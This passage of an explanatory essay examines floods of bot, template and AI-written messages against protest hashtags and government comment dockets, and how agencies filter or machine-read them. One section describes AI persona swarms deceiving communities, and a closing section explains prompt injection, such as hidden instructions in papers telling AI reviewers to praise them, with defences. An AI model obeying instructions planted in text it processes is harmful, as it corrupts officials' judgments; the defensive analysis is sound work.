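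Some of the harm in Mexico also had little to do with volume. In Motherboard's *Mexico's Troll Bots Are Threatening the Lives of Activists*, the activist Alberto Escorcia said that many people who were threatened on Twitter stopped posting criticism and going to protests. A single credible threat can have that effect. Sending thousands may make the sender harder to identify, but the threats keep people home through fear rather than by burying a hashtag they read.

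### Flooding as censorship in China

The Chinese government can have posts deleted from domestic platforms, but it also adds many of its own. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyses leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi Province. The emails contained 43,757 posts that officials had written as if they were ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year nationwide.

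About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200, none argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had assumed that the writers did this. The researchers looked for signs of automation and found that people had written the posts. The writers are known as the "50-cent party" after their rumoured pay per post, but nearly all the posts came from government offices, and there was no evidence of payment by the post.

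The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district office reported creating hundreds of posts on themes such as local economic development. Another burst followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi. King and colleagues conclude that the aim is to draw attention away from events that could lead to collective action, though they can't be certain of each burst's purpose and didn't test whether readers were distracted. Of the leaked posts whose site was known, 53% were comments on government websites, where people seem unlikely to look for news of a riot.

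Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, developed the idea in her book *Censored* (2018). She distinguishes three kinds of censorship: fear, which punishes people for speaking or reading; friction, which makes information slow or awkward to reach; and flooding, which surrounds it with competing material. Friction and flooding add only a little to the time and effort needed to find information. A determined activist will make that effort, but most people have limited time for politics and will read whatever comes first. They are also less likely to resent censorship they don't notice.

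On this account, a flood can succeed even if every committed activist gets round it, because it cuts them off from the mildly interested people who would turn a small march into a large one. Researchers would struggle to detect this by studying activists, who are the easiest people to find.

Deliberate floods can be hard to recognise. In November 2022, as people in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules, Twitter users who searched for those cities' names in Chinese found page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling. Some observers suspected the Chinese government of burying news of the protests. Others replied that such advertisements had filled these searches long before then, which makes sense because escort services advertise by city.

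If the second explanation is right, commercial spam hid the protests without anybody intending it. Comparing the spam before and during the protests could help settle the matter, but even a rise wouldn't prove that the government was responsible, because spammers also chase popular search terms. The effect on readers looking for news was the same either way. But China blocks Twitter, so few of the protesters could have relied on it to organise, and the spam probably did more to hide events from the outside world than to stop people in China from organising.

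### Real people against the #MahsaAmini movement

Iran's government also had supporters willing to post under their own names. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her hijab, and protests spread across the country. Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, collected 78,088 Persian tweets from the first two months of the protests that had more than 1,000 likes. Human coders identified 1,388 accounts that supported the regime and classified their 6,170 tweets.

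Kermani and colleagues judged about 84% of these accounts to be probably uncoordinated, and only 4% to be fake. Insults and other incivility were the main tactic, at almost 40%, while false information made up 8.4%. The most common aim was to change the subject, for example from police violence to the behaviour of protesters or the faults of Western countries. They suggest that the insults were also meant to use up protesters' time and energy by provoking them into replying.

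A bot filter would miss this kind of diversion because the accounts belonged to real people. Few of their tactics depended on falsehoods that a fact-checker could correct.

The study is much weaker evidence about floods, however, because the researchers looked only at popular tweets. Their sample is equivalent to about one in 2,600 of the more than 202 million tweets that carried the Persian hashtag in those months. Thousands of fake accounts whose posts nobody liked would not appear in it, although such posts can still bury other tweets. A sample like this would have missed most of the Syrian bots, unless they had liked one another's tweets as much as they retweeted them.

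The finding about coordination is also less clear than it looks. The paper describes ordinary accounts copying the tweets of prominent regime supporters, and many users posting differently worded praise on the same theme. It concludes that this activity was not automated but was probably well organised. It suggests that the state may have assigned the work to government employees, but has no direct evidence. Less than 8% of the popular tweets in the sample came from accounts classed as pro-regime, so the regime's supporters did not dominate the part of the conversation that most people saw.

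### Do floods keep people apart?

Few studies follow individual users to see how contact with bots affects them. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) looked at tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, in late 2019. It compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 similar people who had not, for 30 days before and after the contact.

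Users who had contact with bots became more negative in tone than other users, but their support for the protests did not change noticeably. Among them, 9% moved towards neutrality, compared with 10% of the others. Contact with bots that imitated grassroots opinion made people tweet more, while contact with other kinds, such as spammers, made them tweet less.

These results are evidence against the idea that bots talk activists out of their cause. They are weaker evidence about floods, which can bury a person's message without that person ever interacting with a bot. The study also measured engagement by what people tweeted, so it can't show whether they went to a protest.

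Two years later, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026), by the same researchers, looked at connections instead of opinions. It mapped who retweeted whom in Black Lives Matter discussions on June 7 and 8, 2020, just after the largest day of protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and then looked at the same people's retweets on September 1 and 2. For each of 3,291 people, it measured how many of the person's human contacts were also connected to one another.

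People whose contacts had more links to bots in June had lost more of those contacts by September. The same was true of 657 small communities, and both losses were concentrated among supporters of the movement. Literary Hub's *How Digital Chatter Manifests in* describes a similar pattern in an animated map of a protest, shown by an activist named Alberto in a Mexican café, in which bots gradually pulled apart a cluster of linked protesters.

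The two findings are compatible because activists can care as much as ever and still lose touch with one another. In the earlier example, the neighbours all wanted a march, but it never took place.

The 2026 study was observational, so something other than bots could explain the losses. The busiest parts of a protest network may attract the most bots and also lose the most when the excitement fades. The researchers adjusted for people's connections before the protests and for how active their accounts were, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their software also classed 55% of the accounts at the core of the network as bots. If some of these were really keen activists, part of the "bot exposure" was contact with people.

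A retweet is also a weak form of connection. In these data, organisers who had moved from Twitter to a group chat by September would look the same as organisers who had fallen out of touch.

Other work finds bots less important. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) cites an experiment suggesting that bots had very little effect on the network of conversations. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) reached the conclusion in its title by studying how content spread during two such events. People who follow a known journalist or organiser can get their news without searching a hashtag. This protects movements with established voices better than new ones, which have no well-known people to follow.

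There is good evidence that a flood can spoil a hashtag for hours or days, but only weak evidence that this keeps people from organising. None of these studies measured turnout at protests. The danger is probably greatest when a movement is new, has a single tag, and depends on strangers finding it.

### AI-run persona swarms

Researchers detected the botnets in Russia and Syria because the bots were crude. The Russian accounts had similar email addresses, and the Syrian ones tweeted around the clock and retweeted each other. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI agents that would be harder to detect.

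By their definition, the agents in a malicious swarm have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. One operator might run thousands of such personas, each with its own slang and posting times. They could join a community months before a protest and win followers. A search that favours accounts close to the user's own contacts, which helped Russians in 2011, would then favour some of the fake accounts.

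Schroeder and colleagues describe several dangers to people trying to organise. AI posts are easy to produce and could fill feeds until human conversation is hard to find. AI personas could target an activist with personalised abuse that looks spontaneous, and drive them out of public life. Doubt about who is real could also push people into private groups. These groups can be safer and more trusting, but newcomers can't find them by searching for a hashtag, so a movement that retreats into them may stop growing.

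The paper calls these harms conditional, and it documents no swarm that has flooded a protest hashtag. Its evidence of present use includes deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. The network has few human readers and seems designed to get its articles into the training data of AI models. These cases show that propagandists use automation on a large scale, but not that AI personas can infiltrate a movement or keep its members from finding one another.

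Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms have a reason to act against swarms, because they lose money if users leave in disgust, although fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. An attacker who only wants to bury a hashtag doesn't need convincing personas, since the gibberish of 2011 could do that. A swarm would be better at getting past filters and making protesters doubt each other.

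A platform with better filters could still suppress a genuine movement if it reacts too readily. Protesters in Mexico experienced this when poisoned hashtags set off the spam filter. Real protests are also sudden and coordinated, and thousands of people posting the same slogan within an hour can look like a botnet. Schroeder and colleagues warn that friendly AI agents sent to answer a swarm could also bury the human voices they are meant to protect if they post indiscriminately.

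## How much does cheap AI text change the threat?

Gibberish is enough to bury a hashtag, so fluent AI text adds little to that kind of flood. It matters more when people have to read the messages, as officials do with a comment docket. Even there, writing the messages is only one of the attacker's expenses.

### What a fake letter costs

The sender of a fake letter needs a text, a name to sign it with and a way to deliver it, and risks being found out.

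Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 300-word letter takes about 400 tokens. The letter costs 0.04 cents at $1 per million tokens and one cent at $25 per million. Some models use more tokens because they plan before they write, and 2,000 tokens of planning would raise the cost to six cents at the higher price. Campaign letters are often much shorter than 300 words. The 2,024 form comments that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* excluded as too short to study had a median length of 113 words.

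Those two prices are only examples, but the cost of a real project from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Schmitz and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to screen 2,288 government services. This cost about $200 in tokens, or nine cents a service, even though the models had to search the web, fill in a long record for each service and then review it.

An attacker can invent names for free if nobody checks them, and names from a stolen database cost little. Recruiting real people who agree to sign costs more. The broadband industry's 2017 campaign paid 49 cents for each supporter it was supposed to be recruiting. AI-written text doesn't help an invented name pass a check against the voter roll. A chatbot might recruit real supporters for less than a marketing firm charges, but if those people consent, their signatures aren't forged.

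Sending messages through an unprotected web form costs almost nothing. If the form has a CAPTCHA, people can be hired to solve it for 0.1 to 0.3 cents each time, at the prices cited in the dispute over Washington's sign-ins. AI agents that can operate a website may do this for less, but the savings would be small.

The risk of discovery is harder to price:

expected penalty per letter = chance of discovery × penalty / number of letters

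Suppose a firm forges 20,000 letters and faces a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty (these numbers are invented). Its expected penalty is $50,000, or $2.50 a letter. If the text of each letter costs one cent, the expected penalty is 250 times that cost. The risk of a penalty may be close to zero for someone in a country whose police won't investigate.

| Part of the cost | Rough cost per letter | What AI changes |
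|---|---|---|
| Text unlike any other letter's | about $5 by hand, a cent or so by machine | almost everything |
| Identity | nothing for an invented name, 49 cents for a supposed supporter in 2017 | very little |
| Delivery | nothing, or up to 0.3 cents with a CAPTCHA | little, since it was already cheap |
| Risk of discovery | $2.50 in the invented example | removes clues in the text, but not complaints from people whose names the forger used |

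### The price of variety

The $5 in the table is the price of 15 minutes' work at $20 an hour. Attackers who didn't mind repetition never had to pay it, because software could fill in a template for almost nothing. So AI hasn't made repetitive floods much cheaper, but it has made it cheap to send thousands of letters that are all different.

In 2017, repetition helped to expose the flood of net neutrality comments. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. An attacker who wanted more variety would have needed people to write the letters. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists evidence on 50 kinds of writing that AI has made cheap. For example, a Californian cybersecurity firm cut the time for drafting a personalised sales email from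 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 letters would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. At a cent each, a model would write them for $200.

Someone still has to read all 20,000 letters. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds, so the total is about 417 hours. If an official's time costs $30 an hour, that comes to $12,500. The reader now spends about 60 times as much as the sender, whereas the sender spent eight times as much as the reader when people had to write such letters by hand.

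Varying the letters also lowers the risk of discovery. If the lack of a shared template cuts the example firm's chance of getting caught from 5% to 3%, its expected penalty drops by a dollar a letter, which is a hundred times the cost of the text.

### Two experiments from before ChatGPT

In 2019, Idaho applied for federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The public comment form was little more than a text box. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss used the docket to test whether a bot could flood it unnoticed.

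Weiss trained GPT-2, a small, free OpenAI model, on 18,896 public comments about similar proposals in 17 states, after changing the place names to Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and used a program on an old laptop to submit those over four days in October. The site stopped responding to his computer after 897 comments, perhaps because somebody had blocked it, but he submitted the rest from other internet addresses. The generated comments made up 55% of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

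He also tested whether people could recognise the machine comments. He showed online workers 20 comments drawn at random from a set of 50 machine comments and 50 others from the same docket, and offered a bonus for accuracy. The 108 workers who had first passed a screening test were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

The test somewhat favored the AI-generated comments. Weiss had discarded the worse half of them, every comment was shorter than 500 characters, and the workers were not officials who knew the subject. The workers also saw only a few comments at a time, whereas an official reading the whole batch might have noticed that most fell into a few themes, such as lost coverage, paperwork and cost. But some of the arguments resembled those that had persuaded courts to overturn work requirements in other states, so an official could not have dismissed them as irrelevant.

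Text of this quality still cost a little in 2019, because somebody had to pick out the usable half. At 15 seconds a comment, Weiss's reading would have taken nearly nine hours. At $20 an hour, that comes to about 17 cents for each comment he kept. Models have improved so much since then that an attacker could skip most of this work.

A year later, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether machine-written letters could pass as human-written in legislators' offices. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote more based on the students' letters. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators.

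Kreps and Kriner compared how often the legislators replied, reasoning that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that was obviously written by a machine. According to their article for Brookings, the response rates differed by only 2% overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health policy. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI-written emails did worse by only about 4%.

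A reply is an imperfect sign of belief, because an assistant can send a standard answer without wondering who wrote the email. The experiment shows that fakes could pass as real, but each office received only about five emails, so it didn't test what happens when thousands arrive at once. Some offices noticed mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as a single father. Kreps and Kriner pointed out that catching such errors took a person, which defeated the purpose of automating the letters. They also expected better models to make fewer of these errors, which has happened.

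Seven years after Weiss's test, however, nobody has published proof that a language model wrote the forged letters in the American campaigns of 2025 and 2026. That isn't very reassuring, because if readers can't recognise machine-written comments, a careful campaign could use them without leaving any sign in the text.

### What people actually send

Schmitz and colleagues published the widest search for real cases in August 2026. They listed 13 areas of government business, from benefits and courts to public consultations. For each area in each of 12 countries, a language model with web search suggested services that AI might be overloading. A model then gathered evidence on each suggestion, another model call reviewed the record sceptically, and a human made the final decision. Only 84 candidates, in 11 jurisdictions, passed. More candidates failed the requirement for a public attribution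 to AI than any other requirement.

In 87% of the 84 cases, people used AI to help them write and did the rest by hand. The study found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. Most senders acted in good faith, but a few cases involved organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

These figures may overrepresent written text, because officials can often guess that a chatbot wrote a piece of prose, while a tax form that an AI agent filled in looks like any other.

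Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim about AI, but they argue that any other explanation would have to account for officials and experts independently making the same mistake in many places. Those mistakes might not be independent, though, because officials in different countries read similar news about AI and may all blame it when their workload rises.

According to the study, the risk should be greatest in services that pay successful applicants but whose difficult paperwork has so far put many people off, such as tax returns and court claims. Channels for public participation, regulatory complaints and information requests made up only 27% of the cases. This makes sense because a comment on a proposed rule earns its writer nothing, so easier writing alone should bring fewer extra comments than extra court claims. A flood of comments is more likely to come from an organisation with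 something at stake.

Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, but more numerous in only 60%. British reports show the same pattern. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, cites an association of local government lawyers as saying that most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be. One ran to about 200 pages. If every email took ten times as long to read, the council clerk who could get through 240 a day would manage 24. Information requests to Transport for London, by contrast, reached a record 4,769 in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak.

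According to the same summary, Britain's information regulator says AI-written requests are often repetitive and may contain irrelevant or invented material, so staff struggle to work out what the person wants to know. Even a single AI-written request can therefore be hard to understand.

Letters objecting to building projects have also changed. The dataset includes consultations on local plans, which set out where English councils will allow building, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. In Wales, Newport City Council is receiving a growing number of comments and complaints written with the help of AI, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*. None of these accounts includes a count of planning objections, so it is unclear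 whether councils are receiving more of them or only longer ones.

### Growth that AI doesn't explain

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards consumers' complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies. It received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). AI may have contributed to this increase, but the totals alone don't show how much.

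*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 was written or heavily edited by a language model. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the method flagged 1.5% of the text before ChatGPT, which must have been false alarms. The figure rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and then levelled off at 17.7%.

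The number of complaints doubled in 2024, while the share of AI text hardly moved. If 17.7% of that year's complaints were AI-written, and nobody would have filed any of them without a chatbot, chatbots added about 570,000 complaints, or roughly a third of the year's increase. The true contribution was probably smaller, since many people were already using chatbots for complaints in 2023. However, the estimates stop before the surge of 2025, cover only complaints with a written account, and may miss AI text that people edited thoroughly.

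In its annual report, CFPB (2026) mainly blames "credit repair and other actors" for misusing the complaint process. Credit repair firms charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit reports, and they can file complaints for many customers. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the bureau also blames social media influencers. The blame on credit repair firms fits Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), which puts credit reporting at 88% of the 2025 complaints. A firm that files in bulk can use AI, but it could also use a template.

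Comments on regulations.gov also began to grow long before chatbots. Marcum and Paine found that the yearly average rose from 46,000 in 2000–2007 to about 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The first increase, about sixfold, came before any language model could write a usable letter. The second was almost as large, but 2016–2025 includes nearly seven years before ChatGPT and only three after, so we can't tell from the average how much AI contributed.

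Comparing individual years wouldn't settle it either, because a few enormous dockets hold a large share of all comments. Marcum and Paine describe the distribution of comments as roughly a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes a docket rarer by the same factor. They add that a strict power law fails in recent years and that another lopsided distribution, the lognormal, fits about as well. Under either distribution, one controversial rule can double a year's total without any change in how people write.

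The Federal Communications Commission's dockets are not in these figures because the agency runs its own comment system. Its 2017 net neutrality docket alone received more than 22 million comments, compared with 19.77 million in the entire dataset that Marcum and Paine analysed. The contractors and the student responsible for most of those comments had no modern language model. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), published months before ChatGPT was released, already described dockets with millions of comments and suspected bots.

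Some of the most inflated counts since then didn't require AI either. In 2026, a single number entered in a form field added 999,999 to a docket's total, and anyone could have padded Washington's sign-in list by typing names.

### Who gains from cheaper writing

AI also helps people contact government who previously found it too difficult. Schmitz and colleagues sort the burdens of dealing with government into learning the rules, doing the paperwork and coping with the stress, and they argue that AI can reduce each one. Earlier technology had a similar effect. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

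They also point out that some governments tolerate administrative obstacles, or even maintain them deliberately, because these reduce the number of claims. A surge in claims to such a service may mean that people are finally asking for what the law already promised them. The surge still creates a backlog, but the service was affordable before only because eligible people gave up.

Cheap AI text may have contributed to a rise in complaints to the housing ombudsman in England, who handles disputes between tenants and landlords. Complaints rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The article links the rise to ChatGPT and notes that some of the new claims to such services come from people with legitimate cases that would otherwise have failed.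 But a change in the law in October 2022 also let tenants complain directly to the ombudsman, which probably explains part of the increase.

*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites evidence by Sang and Bae that American consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints. Someone who finds formal English difficult can now send a letter as polished as a lawyer's, which makes polish less informative. Narayanan cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, the site that Galdin and Silbert also studied. Using AI raised a worker's chance of a callback by 51%, while the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 51%. AI helped weak writers and reduced the advantage that good writers had gained through effort.

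This loss matters mostly when a regulator uses letters to judge how strongly people feel. If the regulator wants facts and arguments instead, a chatbot improves the docket when it helps a farmer clearly explain a drainage problem.

### Where AI changes the kind of threat

AI text changes almost nothing for petitions, sign-in lists and comment counters, because adding an entry requires no prose. It also makes only a modest difference to a company that forges public support to give political cover to a friendly official. The company needs many names, and the official may not care whether the letters repeat one another.

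AI-generated text creates a different kind of threat where officials have to read free text and answer its substance. In 2017, software could reduce more than a million template letters to a small reading job, which is one reason the FCC could continue its net neutrality proceeding. A million letters that share no template would be hard for that software to group. They could also contain plausible claims that officials can't check without contacting the writer, such as a nurse's account of patients who lost their coverage. Exhaustion and burial, which were the smaller problems in the net neutrality docket, could then become serious.

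AI also removes one way of telling an attack from a surge of sincere messages, because a forged letter and a sincere one may now come from the same chatbot, with the same tidy paragraphs and the same invented court case. A regulator that treats AI prose as a sign of fraud will reject sincere letters and miss forgeries that have been lightly edited.

So far, attackers have used AI text much less than they could. The documented floods mostly relied on scripts, templates, and stolen or invented names, while the documented surges of AI text came mostly from people who meant what they sent. But an attacker who wants 20,000 convincing letters no longer needs many people to write them. The main obstacles now are getting the names and the risk of discovery.

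## Can institutions filter, read or sample their way through a flood?

An institution can leave its channel open and change how it handles the messages it receives. It can group or filter them, have software read them, or ask a small random sample of people its questions instead. Honest citizens then don't have to pay a fee or prove their identity before writing, but the institution has to tell useful messages from useless ones.

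### Grouping letters that match

Software that sorts public comments usually starts by finding copies. It removes trivial differences, such as capital letters, punctuation and the sender's name, then computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the remaining text. Identical texts get the same fingerprint, so the software groups letters whose fingerprints match.

Changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so a second pass looks for near-copies. A common method cuts each letter into every run of three consecutive words and compares the two sets:

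similarity = runs that both letters contain / all the different runs in the two letters

A 300-word letter has 298 runs of three consecutive words. Suppose two letters come from one template with 13 one-word gaps, and software fills every gap differently. Each changed word alters the three runs that contain it, so the letters share 259 of their 337 distinct runs, a similarity of 77%. Letters that two people write separately about the same rule would rarely share more than a few runs.

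The program then links every pair above a chosen threshold, say 60%, and treats each linked set as a group. An official reads one letter from each group, plus any sentences that individual senders added. A docket of 22 million comments has about 240 trillion pairs, so real systems first compare short summaries of the letters to find likely matches.

US law allows this shortcut. Texifter, which sells comment-analysis software, quotes an Administrative Conference recommendation that agencies must consider all comments but need not have a person read every identical or nearly identical one.

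If a language model writes every letter from scratch, two letters can make the same argument with almost no runs of words in common, and the second pass finds no match. Newer software therefore compares meanings. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then groups letters whose embeddings are close.

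This saves reading time, but the groups reveal less about where the messages came from. Near-identical wording suggests a common source, but thousands of strangers may independently dislike a rule for the same reason. A group of letters about heating bills may include one from a landlord who reports that the approved heaters need more power than her building's wiring can carry. A loose similarity threshold hides her letter in a large group, and a strict one leaves officials with thousands of small groups.

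### Can detectors pick out AI text?

A regulator might instead try to set aside all machine-written messages. Detectors estimate from word choice and sentence patterns whether a language model wrote a text, but they sometimes flag human writing.

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human text will flag 500 of 10,000 genuine comments. Suppose the docket also contains 2,000 machine-written comments, and the detector catches 80% of them. It flags 2,100 comments, and people wrote 24% of those. If there are only 200 machine-written comments, it flags 660, and people wrote 76% of them. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the regulator doesn't know in advance how many comments are machine-written.

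Early detectors were much worse than this for some writers. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. The best recent detectors are much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. One commercial product, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI text, even in passages of 50 words or fewer and in text that other software had reworded to disguise its origin. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much AI text. At that rate, a regulator would wrongly flag 50 of the 10,000 genuine comments.

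Nobody knows how long such a lead will last. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from machine writing, although they note that *Clarkesworld* reopened after saying it had found an adequate way to separate the two. An attacker with access to the same detector can test letters on it before sending them.

A perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a text, which is a poor guide to whether a real person stands behind it. By 2024, language models appeared to have written about 18% of the text in US consumer complaints. If 18% of the 10,000 genuine commenters had used a chatbot, the detector would flag 1,800 of them. It would probably pass most of the fake comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket, because people wrote the templates behind them.

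Labelling computer-generated comments, as the Administrative Conference recommended in 2021, makes more sense than deleting them, because a comment can be useful whoever wrote it. If a chatbot writes that a draft cites the wrong table of pollution limits, an official can check the table. The Conference also says that an agency relying on such a comment should say so in the final rule.

### Having a model read the comments

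Reading letters with a language model costs about as much as writing them with one. At $1 to $25 per million tokens, reading 20,000 letters of 300 words costs between $8 and $200, compared with about $12,500 if officials read them. This removes most of the sender's cost advantage, at least until a person has to check the results.

Governments have started to use such tools. Officials introduced AI tools in response to 21 (25%) of the 84 surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They responded explicitly to 56% of the surges, and nearly half of those responses involved AI. In the vast majority of the AI cases, the tool handled one step, such as judging the sentiment of comments on English local plans. The study covers only services that had a surge, so the 25% doesn't show how common the tools are across government. The researchers also didn't measure whether the tools worked.

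In the United States, the CDO Council (2021), a body of federal chief data officers, piloted language-processing software for comments more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report, says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal. It also says the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

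To help an agency answer objections, software has to identify the arguments in the comments, not just show that 80% of commenters are opposed. Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, tries to do this by imitating the way human analysts work. It processes all the answers to a consultation question and proposes a list of common themes, which policy staff edit and approve. A language model then labels each answer with the themes it mentions, and officials correct the labels. A planned dashboard will show how often each theme came up.

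### How accurate is machine reading?

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked its labels. The main measure was the F1 score, which falls when a tool adds a wrong label or misses a right one:

F1 = 2 × right labels / (2 × right labels + wrong labels + missed labels)

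For example, if the tool labels an answer "cost" and "safety", and the reviewer keeps both and adds "training", the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of the answers. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same labels 62% of the time. By this measure, the tool disagreed with reviewers only slightly more than the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

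That comparison may make the tool look better than it is. The officials saw its labels before choosing their own, and accepting a plausible label is easier than thinking of a missing one. The organisation that built Consult also ran the test.

Makinson and colleagues care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, and they found that errors barely affected the ranking. But on one question, the tool ranked theme A first, with 318 answers to theme B's 277, while the reviewers ranked B first, with 329 to A's 250. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places in the ranking.

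The tool was weakest at identifying answers whose theme was missing from its list. It labelled only 47 answers "other", while the reviewers used that label 793 times. About a third of the time that reviewers added "other", they were replacing the tool's label "no reason given". Some of these corrections were mistakes or just recorded a negative tone, and most of the missing themes had been on a longer list before the process shortened it. But the tool had also recorded "no reason given" for some people who had given one.

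This matters more to a US agency than the average score, because a court may ask about one unanswered objection rather than the ten most common themes. Suppose software recognises a new argument 80% of the time. If ten people make the argument, the software will almost certainly find it, but if only one person does, the software will miss it one time in five. Reading a small random sample would still be far worse. The office that could open only 250 of 20,500 messages had about a 1% chance of seeing any particular letter. Agencies with too many comments to read should therefore use software to find arguments, but they shouldn't treat its failure to find one as proof that nobody made it.

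The cost savings also depend on how much people check. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a British government page, analysing about 500 consultations a year costs an estimated £20 million, or £40,000 each. Initial testing suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per answer, or about 128 hours for 20,000 answers. But the answers were short, and even those that took over a minute averaged only 138 words. Checking every label on 300-word letters would take much longer. The government plans to stop checking every response in some large consultations. The Scottish reviewers liked that idea but wanted more confidence in the labels first.

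### Legal risks

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to make reasoned decisions, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts may overturn rules made with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This is a bigger problem if the software decides what to do about an objection than if it finds the objection and shows an official the original letter. An official who reads the letter and writes the answer can explain the reasoning without explaining the software.

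Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants agencies to keep AI out of rulemaking altogether. The group's *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) cites a warning that agencies' engagement with the public could become superficial if AI both reads the comments and drafts the replies. It also cites a complaint in which the National Student Legal Defense Network alleges that the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments.

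In an abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed. Opponents therefore can't tell which rules to challenge. A 2022 law makes agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry for a comment-sorting tool needn't list the rules it was used for. Disclosing AI use in each rule would let commenters check whether the software had understood them, but it would also invite lawsuits, so agencies have little reason to volunteer it.

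### Comments written to steer the software

A language model receives both its instructions and the comments as text, so it may treat a sentence inside a comment as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive assessments. Comment dockets are more exposed than academic publishing because anyone can submit text or attach a file.

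An agency can limit the damage from hidden instructions by having the model label each comment separately, so that an instruction can distort only the label of the comment that contains it. If the model summarizes thousands of comments together, one comment could affect the whole summary. Staff can also convert attachments to the text a human reader would see, and check the model's labels against their own reading of a few hundred randomly chosen comments. Since most comments become public, opponents can look for hidden text too.

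A flood of comments could also mislead the software without hidden instructions. Consult builds its themes from all the answers and then shortens the list, so if 20,000 generated letters bring up dozens of side issues, those could push a real but rare concern off the final list. Grouping near-copies first would help against template letters, but less against varied ones. The Scottish test doesn't show how well the tool would handle a flood, because it used an ordinary consultation.

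### Asking a sample of senders

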